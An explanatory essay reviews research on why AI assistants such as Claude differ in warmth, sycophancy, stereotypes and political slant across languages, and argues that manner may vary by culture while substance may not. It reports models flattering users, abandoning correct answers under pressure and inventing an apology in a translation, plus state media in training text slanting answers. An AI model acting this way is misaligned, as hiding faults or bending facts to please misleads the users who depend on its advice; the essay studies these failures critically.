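Anthropic can inspect Claude's training data and still doesn't know why Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian, although it suspects the cause is that the amount and mix of training text differ between languages. Outside researchers have to work less directly, by comparing how people in different countries write, training small models on chosen text, or examining the internal activity of models that anyone can download. With some confidence, they have traced one difference in how models respond across languages to training text, but it concerns opinions about governments rather than warmth.

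### How a manner could arise by accident

During pretraining, a model gets better at predicting text by using every available clue about the writer, including the language. If most Indonesian text online were advertising, the model would learn to predict upbeat phrasing in Indonesian, and an assistant built on it might sound upbeat to Indonesian users. This could happen without anyone intending it, and without any training text about what Indonesians are like.

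Different kinds of text should leave different traces:

| Kind of text | What a model could learn from it | Expected difference between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a nation | What people believe about its members | Appears mainly when the prompt names the country |
| Text by a language's speakers | How people usually write in that language | Appears with the language alone, in models from several developers |
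| Translations, mostly from English | An English manner in other words | Small, because replies resemble the English ones |
| Examples of good assistant behaviour | How to treat a user | Varies by developer, and is largest where examples are scarce |

Descriptions of a nation also vary with the language they are written in. Foreigners wrote most of the English text about the Russian character, whereas Russian text contains more of what Russians think of themselves. A model that has learned the foreign-film stereotype of the cold Russian should therefore show it more when playing a Russian in English than when answering a Russian user in Russian.

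Translations dilute any differences that come from speakers' own writing. If original Hindi text were warmer than English text, but half of all Hindi text were translations only as warm as English text, the average difference between the two languages would be half the difference found in original writing.

### What Canadian and American tweets sound like

Snefjella and colleagues tested whether a nation's ordinary writing could convey its stereotype. They chose Canada and the United States, which share a language but have contrasting stereotypes. From February 2015 to February 2016, they collected 44 million English tweets with GPS coordinates. After they filtered out place names, spelling differences and automated accounts, 37 million remained.

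They then scored each word by how strongly it leaned towards one country. Let c be a word's count in Canadian tweets, u its count in American ones, and t the two together. If the two sets of tweets are the same size, the score is approximately

z = ln[(c + t)/(u + t)] / √[1/(c + t) + 1/(u + t)]

Adding t to both counts keeps rare words from scoring high by chance. A word with 3 Canadian uses and 1 American use scores 0.6, while a word with 3,000 and 1,000 scores 18. The researchers required a score of at least 5.9 in either direction. Of 2.8 million words, word pairs and emojis, 6,061 were classed as Canadian and 3,393 as American. The other 99.66% showed no reliable difference.

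The most Canadian word was "great", followed by others such as "thanks", "amazing" and "hockey". The most American word was a common swear word, and the American list also included "lol", "ain't", "hate" and "mad". About 200 people read the 120 most Canadian words and another 200 the 120 most American ones, after the researchers had removed the most offensive. Without being told of any country, the readers rated the person who used these words on the 30 scales of the National Character Survey. These are some of the averages, from 1 to 5:

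| Facet | User of Canadian words | User of American words |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.89 | 3.59 |
| Anxiety | 1.87 | 3.10 |
| Warmth | 4.14 | 3.02 |
| Altruism | 3.90 | 2.43 |
| Competence | 3.88 | 2.34 |
| Assertiveness | 3.25 | 3.64 |
| Excitement seeking | 3.83 | 3.86 |

Snefjella and colleagues calculated the gap between the two imagined people on each facet. These gaps correlated at .85 with the gaps between the stereotypes of Americans and Canadians, and at −.04 with real differences in self-reported personality.

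The American list contained a lot of African American slang, so readers may have been responding to the writer's apparent race. In a second test, the researchers removed the most strongly racialized words, added emojis and shuffled the order. The correlation with the stereotypes was still .77, but the average gap on the five-point scales shrank from 0.94 to 0.40.

Readers may also have recognized the country and applied a stereotype they already held. This is a real possibility for the American words, since 67 of the 73 people who named a nation in the first test said American. It is less likely for the Canadian words, since only 29 of 70 people said Canadian and 27 said American, even though the list included "hockey" and "eh".

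The .85 correlation may also reflect one overall impression rather than thirty separate judgments. Readers rated the user of American words worse on every facet of neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and Canada's stereotype is flattering on the same three traits. Readers would produce much of that correlation just by finding one person nicer than the other. The cheerful Canadian words may also reflect a real difference, because 46% of Canadians described themselves as very happy in the World Values Survey, compared with 34% of Americans.

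If the result holds for other countries, a model could resemble a national stereotype just by imitating ordinary text well, without learning from jokes or prejudice. The resemblance should be weaker in a model than in this study, though, because the readers saw only the few words that differ most, while a model learns from all of them.

Later training can also override the manner an assistant learns from text. ChatGPT and Claude learned from an enormous amount of American writing, yet they don't swear at people who write to them in English. The tweet study's American persona evidently doesn't fully carry over to an assistant. Assistants might keep more of the manner of a language's writers where developers have done less later training.

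### Changing the text and testing the model

Snefjella and colleagues did not train a model on the tweets, but Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) trained models on different kinds of English writing in *Experiences Build Characters*. They made eleven variants of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, by continuing its pretraining on text such as legal, biomedical or literary writing. They used the same amount from each source, about 69 million tokens (words or fragments of words), and then gave the variants a Big Five questionnaire.

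The variants' scores differed, which supports the idea that text alone can shift a model's measured personality. Wang and colleagues also report that variants trained on text with more commands, such as "click here" or "add the flour", scored higher on extraversion. They call this link causal, but the collections of text they compared differ in many ways besides commands. To isolate the effect, they would have to train on two versions of the same text, one with the commands rephrased. The questionnaire scores also have the weaknesses found in other tests of models, and show little about how a variant would treat a user.

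A similar experiment could test the argument about tweets. Researchers could train one copy of a model on Canadian tweets and another on American ones, then compare their replies before and after giving both the same assistant training. If the Canadian copy was kinder only before the assistant training, the tweets would have had a real effect, but users wouldn't encounter it.

### China's state media and answers in Chinese

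The strongest evidence that training text causes a difference between languages comes from research on politics. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) combines six studies to explain why models' answers about China's government are more favorable in Chinese than in English.

Researchers first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models, for news that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million Chinese documents that overlapped heavily with this state-coordinated text. These made up 1.64% of the total and were about 41 times as numerous as the documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site,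 so most of this text had spread elsewhere on the web.

Commercial developers don't disclose exactly what they train their models on, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized the state's phrases. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases and checked whether it completed them. GPT and Claude models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models, which completed the phrases at much higher rates.

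Waight and colleagues next ran an experiment with Llama 2, an open model trained on very little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or general web text. They gave every version the same instruction training in English. They asked each version about China's leaders and institutions, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the answer of a model without the extra Chinese text.

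All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time. After 64,000, the model's answer in Chinese was that China was not an autocracy, while the version trained on general web text still gave the opposite answer. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread more to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, than to languages such as Spanish.

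The English instruction training came after the Chinese text and did not erase its effect, which is the detail that matters most for demeanour. An assistant's answers in one language can therefore keep the slant of that language's pretraining text even when its later training was in another language. But the English training taught the model to follow instructions, not to be neutral about China, so it did not test whether English training can remove a slant when developers try to.

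Finally, the researchers put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell the original language. When nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers about China, they chose the one originally in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, so GPT-3.5 wasn't simply more positive about everything in Chinese. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked.

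The pattern extended beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, models tended to describe a country's government more favourably in its national language where the press was less free. A correlation between countries can have many causes, but the trend did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China, so it isn't a general tendency to describe governments favourably in those languages.

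*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier comparison of two Chinese-language encyclopedias. Yang and Roberts trained word embeddings, which represent each word by the words that appear near it, on Chinese Wikipedia and on Baidu Baike, which is censored. The Baidu Baike embeddings linked democracy and elections with more negative words. Both encyclopedias are in Chinese, so the language itself can't explain the difference.

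Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they added the state media at the end of their small model's pretraining, when text probably has more influence, and that they don't know how closely this resembles commercial training. To find out whether the state-coordinated text has the same effect on a large model, a developer would have to train one with and without it. Warmth may also be harder to trace than politics, because researchers can search for the phrases a government repeats about a few subjects, while encouragement takes many forms in any language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extends the search for state media in pretraining data to 114 languages, but it too is about political narratives.

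### Stereotypes that change with the language

Models also express different stereotypes in different languages, even when nobody asks for them. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a religion or level of income, and a situation, such as a job interview. Other models then recorded which characteristics the storywriting model had added. The researchers counted an association between the specified fact and an added characteristic if it was statistically significant and the characteristic appeared at least twice as often as usual.

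British raters judged 15% of the associations harmful. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. In English, for example, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. Models usually produced fewer harmful associations about a group in languages where that group is the majority, and more in languages where it is a minority.

This fits the idea that models learn from what speakers write, since people tend to write more kindly about their own group than about outsiders. But Le Jeune and colleagues did not search the training text for the same associations, so their results don't establish this. They also found no clear link between the number of harmful associations in a language and the amount of text available in it. The stories show how models portray other people, which may have little to do with how they treat the person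 they are talking to.

A shared language can hide differences between countries here as well. In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) tested six models on Reddit posts by local users in English, Spanish, French and German. Gender bias was greatest in Spanish, and racial and religious bias was greatest in German. But the models showed more bias on posts from Mexico than on posts from Spain, and more on posts from Australia than on posts from Canada. Because the posts differed, these gaps may reflect what people in each country discuss rather than what the models associate with the country.

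Naming a nationality produces stereotypes more directly. *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) assigned nationalities to models and asked them about emotions. The models attributed shame, fear and joy unevenly across regions, and their answers often differed from those of real people, especially for negative emotions. Text that describes nations would be expected to produce this pattern, but the study did not trace the answers to any text.

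Stereotypes inside a model seem to be partly separate for each language. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of internal activity linked to stereotypes in three small models and switched off the patterns one at a time. Only 6% to 18% of the patterns they evaluated had effects that met their standard for language independence. Suppressing a stereotype in English might therefore leave much of it in place in Korean. The experiment doesn't show where the patterns came from.

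### How well training in English carries over

Some of the manner that developers teach an assistant in English carries over to other languages. In *Personality Vector* (2025), researchers trained a model on English dialogues that expressed a personality trait, calculated how the training had changed the model's internal numbers, and added the same changes to a Korean and a Chinese model. Both models' personalities shifted in the intended direction. If the manner carried over perfectly, an assistant would come across the same way in every language, whatever the pretraining text was like.

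The assistant's overall character carries over less evenly across languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 31 languages. They took the difference between the model's average internal activity when it answered normally and when it played assigned roles. This gave them a direction that separates the assistant from the characters it can play. They compared the languages' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

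Similarity to the English direction averaged .74, ranging from .38 for Swahili to .91 for Spanish. Two separate measurements agreed at .97 in English and .89 in Swahili. If the true directions were identical, random error of that size would lower the similarity only to about √(.97 × .89), or .93, so the Swahili direction does differ from the English one. Languages with more web pages tended to have directions closer to the English one (a rank correlation of .77).

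That supports Anthropic's suggestion about the amount of data, but Chinese is a large exception. Chinese text is plentiful on the web and probably even more so in Qwen's training data, yet its similarity to English was only .62. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese persona may include a habit of following rules on sensitive topics, which would suggest that the difference comes from what the model learned rather than how much. They say they can't test any of these explanations without the training data. Their measure also doesn't show whether a persona is warm or cold.

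Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, relates more closely to the contrast between warmth and rigour. According to *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), all six models tested were more sycophantic in languages with little or no training data than in languages with plenty. The gap between languages with the most training data and those with none ranged from 11 to 36 percentage points. This would be expected if training teaches models to resist pressure mainly in the languages it covers.

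But *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found the reverse in one model, Qwen, which answered most accurately in English but also abandoned correct answers under pressure most often in English, about 64% of the time. Llama gave in at similar rates in every language, and GPT seldom gave in in any language. All developers can draw on much the same web text, so the amount available in each language can't explain these differences between models. The differences must depend partly on each company's choices, such as which text it uses and how it trains its models.

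In *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026), four models were more sycophantic in Hindi than in English, three of them significantly, and the gap was largest for requests for advice. The Hindi prompts had been adapted to Indian culture. When the researchers gave one model literal translations instead, its sycophancy stayed close to the English level. That result is imprecise, but it suggests that Claude's warmth in Hindi may be a response to cultural details in the requests, such as the role of a user's parents in a decision, rather than to the language. Anthropic's controls might miss this cause.

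Developers can fill gaps in their training data with translations. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), for example, used an OpenAI model to translate 3,000 English examples of better and worse replies into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. This should make a model behave more consistently across languages. But it also teaches the preferences behind the English examples, so if Koreans expect a different tone from an adviser, the model won't learn that from the translations.

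More training does not always weaken national associations either. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much naming the United States rather than India in a prompt mattered when the prompt also gave a relevant personal preference, such as an attitude to risk. Later training reduced the country's relative influence in three model families, increased it in one, and had no clear effect in two.

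An experiment on Claude's warmth in Hindi would need to vary the pretraining text and the assistant training separately. A developer could start with one pretrained model and make three versions: one trained on assistant examples only in English, one on the same examples translated into Hindi, and one on examples written by Hindi speakers. If the translated examples made the Hindi replies as rigorous as the English ones, the likely cause would be a shortage of Hindi assistant training. If the replies stayed warm, the developer could then repeat the pretraining with a different mix of Hindi text, which costs far more. The third version would show whether Hindi speakers' own examples make the model even warmer.

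## When a difference between languages is appropriate

A full explanation of why Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian would not settle whether it should be. If the difference came from a shortage of training text, it might still happen to suit Hindi speakers. Claude could also copy local habits faithfully and still give them bad advice. Whether a difference is appropriate depends largely on which part of the reply changes.

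### Three layers of a reply

The linguistic form of a reply includes its greeting, its level of formality, how it addresses the user and any honorifics (words or endings that show respect). Its demeanour may be warm or cool, direct or roundabout. Its substance is the information it gives the user, including the faults and risks it mentions and how much confidence it expresses.

Suppose someone with $60,000 in savings wants to open a bakery and asks an assistant for feedback on the plan. The plan expects $20,000 a month in sales and $15,000 in costs, but it leaves out $8,000 in wages. With wages included, the bakery loses $3,000 a month and the savings last 20 months. If sales are also a quarter lower than expected, it loses $8,000 a month and the money runs out in less than eight. Here is how the assistant might reply in English and in Japanese:

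| Layer | English reply | Japanese reply | May they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | First name, informal greeting | Family name with an honorific, polite verb forms, few pronouns | Yes |
| Demeanour | Starts with the missing wages | Thanks the user and praises the choice of site before turning to the wages | Yes, within limits |
| Substance | The plan loses money; the savings last 20 months, or under eight if sales disappoint; the assistant can't judge the sales forecast without knowing the area | The same | No |

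The Japanese user reads a little further before reaching the bad news but has just as much reason to change the plan. The user would have less reason if the reply only suggested "another look at staffing" and never mentioned the loss.

Demeanour and substance can't be separated completely. An assistant that calls the missing wages "a small point to tidy up" has mentioned the fault but misled the user about how serious it is. The weight it gives each fault is therefore part of the substance too.

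Literal wording can also make two replies look more different than they are. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, give the example of an employee whose boss asks whether a report will be ready by five o'clock. An American might answer "No", while a Japanese employee might say "It is possible", which someone who knows the convention understands as doubt. To compare replies about a plan in two languages, researchers should therefore ask readers in each language what is wrong with the plan, how serious the problem is and whether they would go ahead. If their answers match, the replies differ only in manner.

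Some differences in substance are legitimate because users' circumstances differ. A bakery in Osaka needs different permits from one in Ohio. But the answer should depend on where the bakery is, so an owner in Osaka who writes in English should still hear about the Japanese permits.

### Adapting to local norms

Japanese verbs have plain and polite forms, so an assistant writing in Japanese has to choose a level of politeness. Keeping as close as possible to its English manner is also a choice, and Japanese readers may find the result rude. This is a good reason for developers to study local norms and train assistants to follow them.

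Tenzer and colleagues tested how much such adaptation matters to readers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translate five e-mails from an American employee to a supervisor into Japanese. The e-mails made a request, declined an invitation, disagreed, apologized and expressed thanks. One prompt asked only for a translation. Another said that the supervisor was Japanese and asked for a polite tone, and a third added rules of Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native speakers then rated all the versions from 1 to 7 for how appropriate they were and how willing the readers would be to do what they asked:

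| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Japanese supervisor, polite tone | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Etiquette rules as well | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Readers found both guided versions significantly more appropriate than the plain translation, but the two guided versions did not differ significantly. Only the etiquette rules significantly increased willingness to comply.

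The readers preferred the adapted e-mails, but the plain translations already scored well, and even the full set of rules added less than a third of a point. Most of the gain may have come from linguistic form. The plain translations kept first names and added a general honorific, while the guided versions used family names, and the etiquette rules also added job titles. The level of directness hardly changed. The results support adapting greetings and forms of address, but they are weak evidence that Japanese users want a gentler assistant. An employee writing to a supervisor also has a clear place in a hierarchy. It is less obvious which relationship should guide an assistant, since it might be like a consultant, a teacher or a shop clerk, who all speak differently.

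One translation shows how adaptation can go wrong. In the original e-mail, the employee asks for two more days because a colleague has not updated a dashboard. Following etiquette rules that people of lower status show humility and apologize often, GPT-4.5 added the phrase "my failure to check properly", which made the employee admit to a mistake that the original had not mentioned. The readers could not object to this because they never saw the English version. Native speakers can judge whether a message sounds right, but they need the facts behind it to judge whether it is accurate.

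Speakers of one language also disagree about what sounds right. The standard deviation of the appropriateness ratings was between 0.8 and 0.9 points for each version, more than twice the largest gap between versions. Forty-one of the 50 readers were women, and the average age was 44, so a sample with more young men might have given different ratings. For a language like Spanish, developers would have to choose among the norms of many countries.

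Norms that suit one situation can be unhelpful in another. Dey, Khanter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?*, asked a model to give feedback on a colleague's presentation. Without cultural information, it said one section was in the wrong place. After a prompt about Japan and its norms of group harmony, it thanked the colleague and offered to discuss some feedback in private. Dey and colleagues consider the second reply socially appropriate, and it may be in a meeting, since the colleague can hear about the fault afterwards. But a conversation with an assistant is usually private already, so if a user has asked for feedback, offering to give it later only delays it.

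### One character everywhere

Developers could instead give an assistant the same character in every language. They would not have to guess a user's nationality, and they could test all languages against one standard. A Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker could also compare the advice they received without wondering whether the assistant had been kinder to one of them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's behaviour, similarly says that Claude's character and values should stay fundamentally stable across different kinds of work.

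An assistant with the same character in every language will still be closer to some cultures than others, which is a problem. Pourdavood compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers to questions from the World Values Survey with the average answers in each country. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (.86), the Netherlands (.85) and New Zealand (.84), and least with those of Libya (.28). The United States came 14th, at .77. If Claude keeps these values in every language, its outlook will be much further from the local average for Libyans than for Germans.

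Pourdavood also claims that Claude holds positions beyond those of any human population. On 31 of 47 questions, its answers were outside the range of all 90 national averages. But this is partly because the study compares a single respondent with averages. The question about having drug addicts as neighbours allows only two answers, scored 1 and 2, and the national averages run from 1.01 to 1.64, so anyone who answers it is outside the range. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude chose 10 out of 10, and the highest national average was 9.02. Some people in that country must also have chosen 10 for the average to be above 9.

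The resemblance to northern Europe is more convincing because it depends on the pattern across 52 questions. But Pourdavood deliberately chose questions on which countries disagree, so the results exaggerate how much Claude differs from most people on ordinary matters. The results may also be out of date, because Pourdavood tested two models from 2025, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that Anthropic overhauled the constitution in January 2026. The study also cannot separate the effect of the constitution from that of the training text.

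Pourdavood then put the questions to Claude as requests for advice and added a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". A separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4 scored each reply on the original survey scale. In three quarters of the comparisons, naming the country made no difference to the score. Claude adjusted its framing slightly, but only 3.5% of all replies left the matter to the user's culture or personal values. (*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found a larger shift in Claude's advice when users named their country, but it used a different scale and had a wide margin of error.)

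Pourdavood notes that people can reasonably disagree about whether this uniformity is good. A universalist would welcome it because everyone gets advice based on equality and personal autonomy. A pluralist would object that the advice may ignore the social reality the user has to act in.

The disagreement is partly about two different things, the values an assistant expresses and the practical advice it gives. In one of the scenarios, a parent asks what to do after a 19-year-old son has come out as gay. An assistant could recommend supporting him whatever country the family lives in. But where homosexuality is a crime, it should also discuss whom he can safely tell. The study could easily miss such a difference because it recorded only one number for the values each reply expressed and a label for how firmly it expressed them. The finding that Claude's values hardly changed between languages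 therefore does not show that it ignored users' circumstances.

Claude's firmness also varied by topic. It gave a clear recommendation in 80% of replies about gender and family, but only 13% of those about moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia. Even an assistant with one character has to decide which questions to treat as settled, and people in different countries would decide differently.

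### Letting the user set the manner

A user's own words may be a better guide than either local norms or a fixed character, and following them doesn't require a theory about what Indians or Russians are like. If someone asks in Hindi for a brutal assessment, the average preference of Hindi speakers is irrelevant. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues list very blunt, harsh feedback as something that Claude does not give by default but that users can request.

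The assistant still needs a way to begin. A first message may consist of a business plan and the words "What do you think?", which reveal little about how the user wants to hear the answer.

An assistant also needs to know local norms to understand the user. Japanese business e-mails usually open with a set phrase that acknowledges the relationship between the writer and the reader. An assistant that interpreted this phrase by English standards might take it for unusual friendliness and reply too warmly.

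The more serious danger is flattery. The would-be baker may be excited about the plan and seem to want praise. If the assistant leaves out the wages to match that mood, the user may lose $60,000. Askell and colleagues warn against sycophancy and against serving people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. The risk may also be greater in languages with little training data, where the models in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* gave in to users more often.

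Users should be able to choose an assistant's manner but not its findings. One reason is that mistakes in manner are much easier to correct than mistakes in substance. Users can notice that an assistant is too blunt or too gushing and ask it to change, but they can't ask about a fault it never mentioned. The case for following local norms is strongest for linguistic form, since the assistant has to choose some form from the first word.

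The default manner will matter most to any users who don't know they can ask for a different one, or who feel awkward giving an assistant orders. A moderate default seems safer than a strong guess based on the language, because it will be less wrong for people who differ from their compatriots.

### Would accurate national averages be the right target?

National stereotypes are a poor basis for that default because they are mostly inaccurate. Developers might instead use personality measurements from each country. Dey and colleagues built CulturalPersonas, a benchmark that scores models by how closely their personalities match those of real people in Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States.

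For each country, GPT-4o drew ten cultural norms from 30 academic articles and wrote 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Two people who had grown up in the country checked the norms and a sample of the questions. Three models then answered in English, after a prompt told them to imagine that they were born and raised in the country and described two of its norms. Dey and colleagues compared the resulting Big Five scores with those of people from the same country, using the Wasserstein distance:

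W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

Here F(x) is the share of people who score x or lower on a trait, and G(x) is the share of the model's scores that are x or lower. W is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If half of a population scores 2 and half scores 4, a model that always scores 3 has the right average, but W is 1. To match the population exactly, the model would have to score 2 half the time and 4 the other half.

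With the multiple-choice questions, the models' distance from the human scores was 12% to 34% smaller than on five existing tests, depending on the country and the test. Dey and colleagues treat this as evidence that their benchmark is better, but a test that makes models look more like people is not necessarily more accurate. The models were the same, and only the questions and scoring differed. The human scores came from a standard 120-item questionnaire, not from the new questions, and the people who took it included only 98 Saudis and 398 Japanese, compared with 212,625 Americans.

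Better data could fix those problems, but it is doubtful that an assistant should aim for such a match. Dey and colleagues argue that people expect assistants to have a personality they can trust and relate to, and that tests which ignore culture may reinforce Western norms. It is plausible that people feel at ease with an assistant that resembles those around them, but the study did not ask users whether they preferred models that more closely matched their country.

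An assistant also has a job to do, and users don't choose advisers at random from the population. Some people in every country are careless, so a model that reproduced the full range of conscientiousness would have to be careless in a similar share of its conversations. That would be useful for simulating survey respondents or writing varied characters, but not for checking a business plan. A model could match only the average, but it isn't clear why anyone would want an adviser with average anxiety, and a nervous user may well prefer a calm one.

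Averages are also a weak guide to individuals. In the observers' ratings that Terracciano and colleagues used, the two cultures furthest apart in conscientiousness differed by about 0.8 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring culture would outscore a random person from the lower-scoring one about 71% of the time. For most other pairs of cultures, guessing from nationality which of two people was more conscientious would be right less often.

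Developers may also mistake local colour for a good match. When GPT-4o-mini had to say how it would respond after upsetting a colleague in Japan, it answered the CulturalPersonas version by saying it would bow deeply and express regret. Dey and colleagues consider this more culturally appropriate than the plain apologies that other tests produced. Bowing is recognizably Japanese, but the model could have drawn the same detail from a stereotype. Dey and colleagues warn against using their results to stereotype individuals.

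### What developers have published

Anthropic's constitution treats the choice of language mainly as a practical matter. Claude replies in the user's language by default, but a company that builds a product on Claude can change this. In one of the constitution's examples, a company has asked for formal English only and a user writes in French. If the company's intention is unclear, Claude might reply formally in both English and French. The constitution does not specify whether Claude should be warmer in one language than in another.

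Its rules on honesty are much more definite and make no exception for any language. Claude should not tell even white lies that many people consider polite, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift. It should not express more confidence than it has or create a false impression through selective emphasis. Askell and colleagues want it to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", which leaves room for kindness. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude should not necessarily claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that the signs are clearer in hindsight.

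These rules allow a warm reply about the bakery but not one that hides the loss. They also apply to Anthropic's example of a business plan that seems better or worse depending on whether the user asks in Hindi or Russian. If both users are in the same circumstances, at least one of them has the wrong impression. A local norm of encouragement would not excuse this, because the constitution holds Claude to a higher standard of honesty than ordinary politeness does.

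The scale of Claude's use makes the problem more serious. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, since its way of responding works more like a policy than a single decision. A mentor in Delhi who is too encouraging misleads a few people, but an assistant with the same habit in Hindi could mislead a large share of those who ask it for feedback. Scale is also a reason not to impose one outlook everywhere, and the constitution lists the homogenization of views as something to avoid.

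OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that adapting ChatGPT to a country may affect its language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". This rule comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected reply must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

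This is close to the division between manner and substance, but it is easier to apply to facts than to advice. Whether the bakery's costs include wages is a factual question, but whether the owner should risk $60,000 on it depends partly on values, and OpenAI also wants localized systems to reflect "cultural norms and values". The requirement to disclose omissions covers only those the law demands, so a model would not have to tell a user about a fault it left out because training had made it too polite in that language.

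OpenAI's first pilot is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, with local curricula and teaching methods. It makes sense for the substance to differ here, because students need to learn what their schools teach. OpenAI also offers governments a version of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens' language and culture. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes reported work with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version for the United Arab Emirates that would fit the local dialect, culture and law.

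In such projects, somebody has to decide what the national culture is. If a government decides, the result may resemble the country's official image more than how its people talk to one another. A model could then learn a national stereotype from its instructions, even if it had learned none from its training text. Developers could reduce this risk by consulting a wide range of speakers, including emigrants and members of minorities.

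Anthropic said in July 2026 that it did not know what kinds of variation users want. It proposes asking them about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of Claude's decisions, and comparing the answers with the values Claude expresses. Trust alone would be a poor measure, because the baker who is never told about the missing wages may trust the assistant completely until the savings run out.
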